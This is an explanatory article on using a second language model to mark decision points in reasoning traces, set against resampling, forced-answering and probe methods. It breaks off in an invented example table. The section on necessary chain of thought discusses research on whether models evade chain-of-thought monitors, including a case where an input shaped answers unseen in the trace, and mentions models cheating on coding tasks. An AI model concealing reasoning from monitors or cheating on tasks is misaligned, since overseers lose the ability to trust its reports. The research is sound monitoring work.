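# Using a second language model to mark decision points in reasoning traces

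## Reasoning traces, decision points and what the judge is asked

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Developers have trained many recent models to write long traces, in which the model restates the problem, tries a method, checks the result and often starts again. Because the trace is in ordinary language, it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. A reader might therefore search it for a decision point, which is the step that settles the outcome or sharply changes it.

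Thousands of such traces are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, read each trace and label its steps. They then treat the labels as data. How far the labels can be trusted depends partly on what the researchers asked the judge to do, and published studies use similar names for quite different tasks.

### What a trace contains

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into the query, the trace and the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the query is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with a shortcut, multiplying five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The shortcut fails because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit drops out, which leaves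 19.

Bogdan and Macar go through the trace again in a shorter post on the same work. In sentence 12 the model checks its first answer, and in sentence 13 it suggests converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. By sentence 43 it has noticed that the result disagrees with 20, and in sentence 66 it explains the error. A reader asked to mark the decision could defend 13, 43 or 66. The researchers had the model continue many times from just before sentence 13, and the continuations that took a different course mostly ended in a wrong answer. By that measure sentence 13 matters most, even though it doesn't contain an answer.

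This was a short trace by current standards. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model in its "thinking" mode wrote hundreds of paragraphs per problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) studied only open models because some companies release only summaries of what their models write.

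### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers must define a step before a judge can point to one. They have no agreed definition, and Belkhiter and colleagues note that the choice varies with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Most studies treat either each sentence or each paragraph as a step.

The most common rule is to start a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the rule by pointing to PRM800K, a dataset in which people graded solutions one line-separated step at a time, but concedes that direct tests of segmentation rules are scarce. But Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *StepWiser* that the rule can put an explanation in one step and its equation in the next. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that it also fails when a model uses single line breaks. Lee and Hockenmaier warn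 that steps may be coarse in one model and fine in another, because a model's formatting comes from its training data.

Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences. A sentence usually makes one point, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs in their mathematical traces needed only one label for the kind of reasoning they contained. When they split 100 traces by sentence instead, they got 1.63 times as many units, and the main patterns stayed broadly the same.

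A language model can also split a trace into steps. This requires an extra call for every trace, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a rule based on each model's typical transition words and compared it with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation. Over 545 traces, 91.5% of the units matched, and in nearly all the rest, the rule had joined steps that GPT-5 Mini separated. Xiong and colleagues trained a model to mark its own steps as it writes.

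The choice of unit matters more for locating a decision than for summary statistics, where it may not matter much. If a doubt and its correction share a paragraph, a judge working on whole paragraphs can't separate them. But splitting the trace into smaller units makes the decisive step a smaller share of all the steps, and so harder to find.

### Why anyone looks for decision points

One reason to mark decision points is to save tokens. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models on five benchmarks. About 87% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, yet the average trace proposed an answer about eight times. Belkhiter and colleagues found that, on problems their models solved, the correct answer was available on average within the first third of the steps. They could stop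 the model early by detecting when it shifted from building an answer to checking it, which saved 20–50% of the tokens on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy.

Decision points also matter for oversight. A person auditing a model may want to know why it chose its answer. If the answer was fixed near the start, the pages that follow are weak evidence about the reasons, and a monitor that only reads the text may detect the decision late. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about safety monitoring in particular. Bogdan and Macar have debugging in mind, a more everyday use. An investigator who knows which few sentences steered a trace can start with those.

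### Three questions for a judge

**Has the trace settled on an answer yet?** This question can refer to two events. Commitment is the point from which the model, if stopped, would give the same answer it gives at the end. The stated answer is the first explicit statement of the answer in the text. A judge has only the text, so it can see the stated answer and any hints before it.

The two events can happen at different times even in very simple tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a small model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and made it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they computed the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". The model's preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before a program could read the answer from the text. The responses were only a few lines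 long, so the result shows that a gap exists but is little guide to its size in a long trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) covers longer traces and reports that in most of them a single sentence took the model from having no guess to its final answer, usually well before the end of the trace.

Studies also word the question differently. Boppana and colleagues ask the judge to predict which option the model will most likely choose. Cheng and colleagues ask in which sentences the model commits to an answer. Their judge therefore marks answer proposals. A trace may contain many of these, and the last one is treated as the commitment.

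**Which steps mattered to the answer?** A step's importance is how much it changes the model's final answer. Du and colleagues ask the judge to rate a step from −1 to 1 by how much it shifts the chance that the model reaches the answer it eventually gave. They illustrate the difficulty with two similarly worded steps from one geometry problem. One suggests a possible error in the problem setup, and the other suggests a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first did not change the chance of the final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

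Some studies ask the judge to label each step by its function. Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating, checking, and managing uncertainty, which includes backtracking. Calculation made up 32.7% of their sentences, planning 15.5%, uncertainty management 14.0% and stating the final answer 0.7%. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses six labels and lets the judge split a sentence that shows two behaviours. Belkhiter and colleagues use 13 types, and Chen and colleagues use 17. The categories have to change outside mathematics. For traces about social and strategic problems, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for spotting leverage over somebody. Boppana and colleagues look only for what they call inflection points, where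 the model backtracks, has a realisation or reconsiders.

The third question is easily confused with the second because a step that begins with "Wait" looks like a turning point. Bogdan and colleagues did find that planning and uncertainty-management sentences influenced the answer more, on average, than calculations did. But that average does not identify the step that mattered in a given trace, and the two self-checks in the geometry problem would probably get the same type label.

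### From trace to label

The pipeline of Cheng and colleagues shows how a judge's labels come about in practice.

1. A first call to the judge lists every distinct answer that the trace proposes, including those the model later drops. For multiple-choice questions a simple text search for option letters does this job.
2. A program puts a numbered tag after each sentence that contains one of those answers. This cuts down the number of sentences the judge has to consider.
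3. The judge receives the question and the whole tagged trace, and selects the tagged sentences in which the model commits to an answer. The prompt excludes intermediate results, questions, bare equations and mere guesses such as "maybe the answer is 5". A guess counts if the same sentence also decides to go with it.
4. If the judge is unsure about a sentence, the prompt tells it to leave the sentence out. It may return an empty list.
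5. The judge replies in JSON, a structured format that a program can read, with the number of each selected sentence and the answer it proposes.
6. The researchers look by hand at every trace in which the judge passed over the last candidate, since the last proposal is the one that stands for commitment.

Cheng and colleagues prefer a cautious judge because missing a proposal in the middle of a trace does little harm, while a false one contaminates their data. They compared the judge's labels with their own annotations of 60 traces. On mathematics, 91% of the sentences the judge selected were correct (precision), and it found 79% of those it should have found (recall). On multiple-choice questions, precision was 87% and recall was 91%. These are good results for a fairly concrete task, but they may overstate the pipeline's accuracy somewhat, since the researchers used the same annotations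 to refine the prompts and all 60 traces came from one model.

In the study by Boppana and colleagues, allowing the judge to abstain serves a different purpose. The judge may answer "N/A" when the text gives no clear sign of a choice, which discourages it from solving the problem itself and presenting its own answer as a forecast. This also tends to make the judge recognise decisions later, because it can answer "N/A" instead of guessing early.

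Researchers usually use labels for single steps as input to further analysis. Boppana and colleagues average the judge's accuracy by position in the trace and count inflection points per step. Cheng and colleagues count proposals per trace. In *Reasoning Jury*, several models judge the same trace and cite numbered steps when they claim a defect. Labels can also guide an experiment. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a judge assigns every paragraph of a game-playing trace to a branch of the search, so that the researchers can delete one branch and run the model again. A wrong label spoils this experiment. For example, if the judge misses a paragraph that confirms the chosen move, the model can copy the move from it.

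### Partial traces and whole traces

Some judges see the trace only up to a certain step. Others see all of it, often with the final answer.

| Study | What the judge sees | What it returns | How it can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, final answer | The trace so far | One of four options | "N/A" |
| Boppana and colleagues, inflection points | The whole trace | Step numbers and types | Reports no inflection |
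| Cheng and colleagues | The whole trace, with tagged sentences | The sentences that commit to an answer | Leaves out unsure cases |
| Bogdan and colleagues | The whole trace, in numbered sentences | Types, and the earlier sentences each one relies on | "Unknown" |
| Du and colleagues | The whole trace, the reference answer and one step to rate | A number from −1 to 1 | No option |

A partial-trace judge, like a live monitor, sees only what the model has written so far. Its labels can therefore be evidence of what a reader could have known at that moment. Tracking a trace this way requires a new call to the judge at every step or interval.

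A judge that reads the whole trace can distinguish a proposal the model kept from one it abandoned ten paragraphs later, and can check whether later steps used an earlier result. However, seeing the outcome may bias its labels for earlier steps. The labels describe the finished trace and do not show that anyone could have identified the decision as it happened.

### Correct steps and steps that changed the outcome

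Many judges instead assess whether a step is correct. Xiong and colleagues built *StepWiser* for this purpose, and developers use such verdicts to reward good steps in training. Correctness and importance are easy to confuse because in both cases a judge reads a step and scores it.

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by its advantage, which is the probability of a given outcome just after the step minus the probability just before it. The second self-check in the geometry problem had an advantage of about 0.42. A mistake can be the most important step in a trace, and a correct step can have an advantage of zero. In their example of a correct step with zero advantage, the model gets a logic problem right from any point in the trace. It has to work out one part of the expression to solve the problem, but it was going to do that anyway, so the step doesn't change the probability.

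The outcome needs to be specified because it can mean either the correct answer or the answer the model actually gave. In a trace that goes wrong, a step that locks in the error raises the chance of the model's own answer and lowers the chance of the correct one. Commitment has the same ambiguity. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as where the model would give the reference answer if forced to answer at once, so a trace that never gets there counts as uncommitted. Zhang and colleagues use the model's own eventual answer, and in one of their tasks they found eight cases of stable commitment to a wrong answer. *Drop the Act* also separates when the model commits from whether its argument is valid, because a valid proof can continue long after the answer is fixed.

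### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the text of a trace is enough for a judge to identify where the model commits to an answer or which steps mattered. Some prefer causal tests, which cut or resample the trace and observe the effect on the answer, or probes, which are small classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal activations. These methods also rest on assumptions, so researchers dispute whether a judge that disagrees with them is wrong. It is also unclear what agreement between judges proves, because they may share the same faults.

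## The case for reading decisions off the text

One practical reason to use a judge is that it takes much less computation than resampling. To measure how much each sentence of a trace mattered, Bogdan and colleagues had the model write 100 continuations from every sentence, or about 14,400 for a trace of average length. A judge can label a whole trace in one call, which is how d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, could search more than a million traces for changes of plan.

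A judge also needs only the text. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the activations that a probe reads, but a judge can label anything the model writes. This advantage is limited when companies release only summaries of the reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, 27 models played a board game against one another, but the researchers could analyse the reasoning of only the 14 whose complete traces they could see.

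Finally, judges often agree with human readers about what a trace contains. Researchers usually report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters most for rare labels. Suppose two readers each mark a random 3% of traces as containing a change of plan. They will agree on about 94% of the traces, nearly always because neither marked the trace, and their kappa will be about zero.

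Kappa tends to be high when the question is simple. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the judge decided whether a model mostly tried to solve a maths problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Over 100 traces, the judge's kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.96. Labelling the steps of agents that search for information is harder, and *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.75 between GPT-5 and human experts, compared with 0.81 among the experts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reviews several earlier schemes for describing the structure of traces and notes that none came with a test of agreement between annotators.

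### A million traces and few moments of insight

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a judge to study whether reasoning models have "Aha!" moments. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 had drawn attention to passages in which the model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", sometimes on the way to a correct answer. A few striking examples can't show how common these apparent insights are or whether they help.

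The researchers trained three small open models with reinforcement learning and saved copies of each during training. Each copy answered every problem eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, attempted 500 maths problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. The two larger models attempted only the maths problems.

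A program first searched each trace for phrases of reconsideration, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". If it found none, it recorded no shift. Otherwise GPT-4o read the trace, cut to 4,096 characters, and applied a rubric that required both an explicit cue and a material change to the earlier plan, such as rejecting a hypothesis, changing the method or resolving a contradiction. Hedges and connectives such as "however" did not count. GPT-4o returned a verdict, its confidence and short excerpts from either side of the first cue, so that a person could audit the label. The program treated an uncertain or malformed verdict as no shift.

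Judges can be biased by an item's position, its length or the model that wrote it. To limit these biases, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro shuffled the order of the traces and required GPT-4o to reply in a fixed format. They also repeated the labelling with five differently worded prompts. On the maths traces, any two prompts gave the same label 98–99% of the time, but the average kappa was only about 0.73 because shifts were so rare that chance alone would have produced around 95% agreement.

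They then compared GPT-4o with human volunteers on 20 traces. It matched the majority vote on 18 of them, for a kappa of 0.79. Its average kappa with individual volunteers was 0.51, compared with 0.42 among the volunteers themselves, so by this measure it agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. But 20 traces is a small sample, and one more disagreement would have lowered the 0.79 to roughly 0.7. The figures also imply that between about a third and two thirds of the 20 traces contained a shift, far more than in the full data, so the test gives little idea of how many false alarms GPT-4o raises when shifts are rare. As a partial check on misses, annotators read 100 traces without any cue phrase and found no shifts.

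Across all models and tasks, 6.31% of traces contained a shift. The results by task were as follows.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
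| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give a pooled comparison for the smallest model, in which 2.6% of traces with a shift were correct, against 16.4% of the rest. This overstates the difference. More than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

The maths results are more informative, but they also need adjusting, because hard problems may produce both more shifts and more mistakes. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the smallest model's gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8, and the apparent benefit on crosswords became too small to distinguish from zero. They also found that only 1.79% of samples met a stricter definition of an "Aha!" moment, which requires that earlier copies of the model failed the problem and rarely shifted, and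 that traces with a shift now do better than average.

Shifts seldom improved accuracy, but they may not have caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong has more reason to change course. In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the smallest model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and its maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering can therefore help, even though an unprompted change of plan usually goes with lower accuracy. The distinction between prompted and unprompted shifts is slightly unclear here, because the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

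### What agreement with people establishes

The kappa of 0.79 supports only the claim that GPT-4o applied the rubric much as a majority of the volunteers did. It is not evidence that the labelled shifts had any effect. To find out whether shifts helped, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had to look at whether the answers were correct, which neither GPT-4o nor the volunteers were labelling, and even that gave them only a correlation.

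The board-game study shows that a sensible label can miss where the decision was made. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, sorted the paragraphs of each trace into preamble, analysis of a particular move, general commentary and "final decision", meaning a paragraph that confirms the selected move. Few readers would dispute that last label. The researchers then deleted the final-decision paragraphs and had three models choose again. The move changed in at most 2.1% of turns, so the earlier analysis was nearly always enough to produce the same move. When the researchers also deleted the paragraphs that analysed the chosen move, it changed in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model.

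More human annotators can make the label "final decision" more reliable, but they would not fix this problem. They read the same text as the judge, and human readers have failed a causal test of which steps mattered.

### Sorting steps by function

Labelling steps by function is a more modest task. It suits a judge model well, because a sentence's function depends largely on its content and its place in the argument.

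*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) takes its categories from a 1985 theory of how people solve problems. The researchers built a set of 7,067 human-verified sentences, which is a much firmer basis than 20 traces. They tried several models as annotators and chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with the human labels.

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 78,955 segments from 330 traces into planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection and conclusion. They gave it the full trace as context because the same equation can be a new deduction in one place and a repetition in another. The labels describe each segment's role, not whether its claims are correct.

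Wang and colleagues also tested whether these labels correspond to anything inside the model. They studied models built as a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In one of these models, a probe that read the router's scores recovered the judge's labels with a score of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for a classifier based on the words alone. The probe did nearly as well when it ignored the first five tokens of each segment, where a giveaway such as "Wait" usually appears. (Boppana and colleagues likewise compared judge-labelled inflection points with probes.)

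They then changed the router's scores for subnetworks associated with behaviours such as planning. Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the generated text by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. The same change to randomly chosen subnetworks usually made the output longer. This is probably the best evidence that functional labels correspond to something real in a model. But it concerns kinds of step, so an investigator can't use it to identify which of the forty planning sentences in a trace settled the answer.

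Problems arise when researchers use a functional label to measure influence. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) prompts the judge to give each sentence one or more functions and list the earlier sentences it depends on. According to the prompt, the results will be used to "build a dependency graph and perform causal analysis". But the judge marks a dependency when one sentence clearly uses another's result or idea, so the graph records how the argument fits together in the text. Only an intervention could show whether the model would have written the later sentence without the earlier one.

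Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used one method to find influential sentences and another to classify them. They wanted to make published traces less useful to competitors who train their own models on them, so they deleted the most influential sentences. To find these, they looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Some parts of the model concentrate their attention on a handful of earlier sentences, and Hartman and colleagues treated those sentences as influential. Gemini 3 then labelled examples of them by type, using the categories of Bogdan and colleagues.

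Their statistics on types came from a program that sorted sentences by keyword, not from Gemini 3. The program counted any sentence without a matching keyword as active computation. Active computation was the most common type among the influential sentences, but the default would push the result that way whatever the traces contained. A judge that read each sentence would have been a better way to assign types. Influence would still have been measured by attention scores, which are only indirect evidence of what caused the answer.

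### When the model needs its trace

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that on hard problems the text has to reveal the reasoning (*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025).

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a question is easy, the model can work out the answer before it writes anything, and the trace may then be a rationalisation that omits the real reasons. If the question is hard enough, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the trace is part of the computation and a reader can see work that the answer depends on. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues explain earlier failures of monitoring by the fact that the models in those experiments did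 not need their traces.

Some evidence supports the argument. Bürger and colleagues know of two earlier sets of experiments in which the model demonstrably needed its trace, and monitors caught the behaviour perfectly or almost perfectly in both. The argument would also explain why monitors have been good at catching models that cheat on difficult coding tasks.

There were already reasons to doubt that a trace's text captures all of the model's relevant computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models do better on some tasks when they get meaningless extra tokens, such as a row of dots. Part of a trace's benefit may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of its content. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can rely on its trace without putting all the relevant computation into words.

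In October 2026 Bürger and colleagues produced a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients with up to 22 attributes each and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only the cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace, so the trace could not have been a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

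Next they removed one attribute from the description, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 traces with it and 2,000 without. From the share of correct answers in each condition they calculated

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 20%, and the attribute must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The true share may be higher, because the attribute may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it. On average, R was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine".

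A judge then read the traces that ended in a correct diagnosis. For each attribute, the judge recorded whether the trace left it out, only mentioned it, or used it in the reasoning. Traces often begin by restating the patient's details, so a mention alone did not count as use. The judge almost never found that a trace used the patient's sex or the thyroxine entry.

Errors by the judge do not seem to explain why the influence was missed. Across three datasets, the judge matched 93–95% of the 498 labels the researchers assigned by hand. For each attribute whose influence went unreported, the researchers also read ten traces in which the judge had found no sign of it. They agreed with the judge every time, so a careful person reading the same traces would have missed the influence too.

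Bürger and colleagues tested a possible defence of the argument, that the model needed its trace for something else, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account only at the last moment. They took traces the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which its answer had settled. They froze the model's internal state for the trace up to that point, added the patient's sex to the description and forced an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning itself, at least in the 13 or 14 patient cases they could test for each attribute.

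How this happens is unknown. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the patient's sex may slightly bias many steps, or that the model may apply different reference ranges to men and women without the trace mentioning it. The result may not carry over to the most capable models or to misbehaviour, since the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters and the diagnoses were harmless. Still, one clear case refutes the claim that a trace must reveal whatever shaped the answer if the model needs the trace to reach that answer.

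This limits every label that rests on the text alone. A better judge or a clearer rubric can't recover an influence that the text leaves out, and a higher kappa would only mean that readers agreed more while still missing it. Suppose a judge marks the sentence in which a trace settles on a diagnosis because of a hormone level. The label may correctly mark where the text reaches its conclusion, but it does not establish that the hormone level was the whole reason, because the patient's sex may have made the model favour that diagnosis from the start. Bürger and colleagues could not say which individual traces were affected either, since their method measures influence only across many samples.

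The argument from necessity may still hold in a narrower form. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become reliable when dealing with the factor itself requires a long, dedicated computation, and they think this was probably the case in Emmons and colleagues' experiments. A model that has to work out a complicated way to cheat would probably have to write down much of the plan, while a bias that slightly shifts each step need not appear in the text at all.

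## The case for intervening on the model or reading its activations

Bürger and colleagues found the influence of a patient's sex by changing the input and counting the model's answers, because neither the judge nor the researchers could see it in the text. Supporters of causal tests generalise from examples like this. They take a decision point to be a fact about the model's behaviour, so calling step 12 decisive means that the model would probably have reached a different answer if it had written something else there. The wording of step 12 may suggest this, but checking it requires intervening and seeing what the model does.

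Researchers can intervene in several ways, which differ in what they hold fixed and how much computation they need. Different interventions can also pick out different steps in the same trace.

### Forced answering

The cheapest test is to stop the model partway through its trace and make it answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this test as "early answering". They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has already settled on its conclusion. They cut each trace after every sentence, beginning with the empty trace, and prompted the model for its single most likely answer. If a* is the answer the model gave after its full trace, the test measures

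F(t) = P(a* | question, first t steps, request to answer now)

The forced-answer importance of step t is the change F(t) − F(t−1). Commitment begins at the first step from which F stays close to 1. The test takes little compute because the model writes only a few tokens after each cut. For multiple-choice questions, Lanham and colleagues didn't need the model to write any tokens, since they could take the probability of each option from its next-token predictions.

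"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model usually had its answer before it wrote anything.

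These figures did not correspond to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it early changed the answer more than on any other task except AQuA. A step can therefore strongly affect the answer without improving it.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used forced answering to check whether a model had fixed its answers early and only justified them afterwards. Accuracy was 0.14 after the second step and 0.27 after the third, and it reached the model's normal 0.56 only after the complete trace. In this case, the later steps helped the model reach its answers.

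Forced answering can miss the step that determines the answer, as Bogdan and colleagues describe. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation that the model always writes near the end. Forced accuracy will be low at every step before the calculation, including the step where the model chose the method that made the calculation inevitable. The test measures what the model can answer at a given step, which may be a poor guide to the answer the trace will eventually reach.

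### Resampling and advantage

To find out where a trace is heading, researchers can let the model continue from the same point many times and count the final answers. Du and colleagues define importance this way, using three quantities from reinforcement learning:

V(s_t) = P(R = 1 | s_t)

Q(s_t, a_t) = P(R = 1 | s_t followed by a_t)

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the question and every step before step t, and a_t is the step the model wrote. R is 1 if the model ends with the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise. The value V is the probability of that outcome averaged over everything the model might write next, and the Q-value is the probability once it has written a_t. Their difference, A, is the advantage. In most of their analyses, Du and colleagues set R to 1 when a continuation gives the same final answer as the original trace.

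The text after one step is the starting point for the next, so the Q-value of each step is also the value at the following step. Researchers therefore need only one batch of continuations per step boundary. The advantages in a trace also add up to the final probability minus the starting one. If the model was 95% likely to give its eventual answer before it began, the advantages add up to only about 0.05, and the trace may not contain a decision point. Du and colleagues found that steps with a large advantage were less common on easy benchmarks, while traces on difficult competition problems almost always had at least one.

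The method takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from every step, which comes to 20,000 for a trace of 400 paragraphs. Even 50 continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.10. That is as large as the smallest change they wanted to detect, so comparing neighbouring steps one pair at a time would produce many false alarms in a long trace.

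The method reduces the noise by assuming that the value stays flat for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm looks for the jumps and pools the continuations from all the steps in each flat stretch. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1.

The measurements revealed patterns that would be hard to find by reading the traces. Du and colleagues classified each trace by how the probability of the correct answer changed. For the smallest model, the correct answer was more likely than not from start to finish in 24% of traces with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Most of the improvement therefore came from problems where success was already likely at the first step, and relatively little from recoveries partway through.

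Wrong answers from the thinking model also rarely had one clear turning point. In 59% of these traces the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually, and in 24% a single step accounted for at least half the increase. When the rise is gradual, a judge that must name one decisive step will give a misleading answer, however carefully it reads the trace. These figures come from one small model on three sets of maths problems, and Du and colleagues excluded its longest traces.

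They also tested the effect of putting a hint in the prompt. For each personal anecdote in a collection, the model had to decide whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time and only 15% of traces contained a consequential step. Sentences that mentioned the hint usually made no measurable difference to the answer, because the hint had already determined it.

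### Thought Anchors

Bogdan and colleagues also resample, but they compare the full distribution of final answers instead of tracking the probability of one. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

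For each sentence S_i, the model generates 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, with a replacement sentence T_i. The sentence's resampling importance is the divergence between the two sets of answers.

This comparison has a weakness. If the next sentence is a routine calculation, the model will usually write the same calculation again, and the two sets will barely differ whether or not the calculation matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore discard replacements that mean roughly the same as the original. They convert both sentences to embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and keep a replacement only if its similarity score is below 0.8, the median in their data. This gives the counterfactual importance:

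importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i differs from S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

A′ is the final answer when the model replaces the sentence, and A is the final answer when the sentence stays.

They applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. From a test of 1,000 maths problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

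By this measure, planning and uncertainty management ranked above calculations and recalled facts, whereas forced answering on the same traces ranked calculations first. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this is because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, while an earlier plan has often already determined that the calculation will happen. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

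In the problem about binary digits, for example, the model's chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which proposed converting to decimal. Forced answering missed the rise completely because the model had only just proposed the conversion and couldn't yet give the result.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, a planning sentence about counting the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A judge's dependency graph also links sentences, but resampling bases the link on an observed change in what the model writes.

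Bogdan and colleagues checked their results against the model's attention. They identified "receiver heads", components that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and found that these attended more to sentences involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking. The attention a sentence received had a correlation of 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the model's later predictions changed. These changes had an average correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The methods agree more often than chance, but the correlations are too low to substitute one method for another when judging a particular sentence.

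The main result has other limits. Twenty traces from ten problems is a small sample, and the model's answers vary on these problems. The importance estimate becomes unstable when few replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence. Du and colleagues add that the KL divergence can't distinguish a step that helped from one that did harm, and that it can rise when probability moves between answers that don't matter. Finally, the result is about types of sentence, and GPT-4o assigned the types, so even this study depends on a judge for half of its main claim, though only for the easier task of sorting sentences by function.

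### One invented trace, three decision points

The following trace and its numbers are invented. A small model has to find the sum of the squares of the roots of x² + 3x − 5 = 0 and ends with the correct answer, 19.

| Step | Text | Resampled probability of 19 | Advantage | Forced-answer probability of 19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | | 0.10 | |
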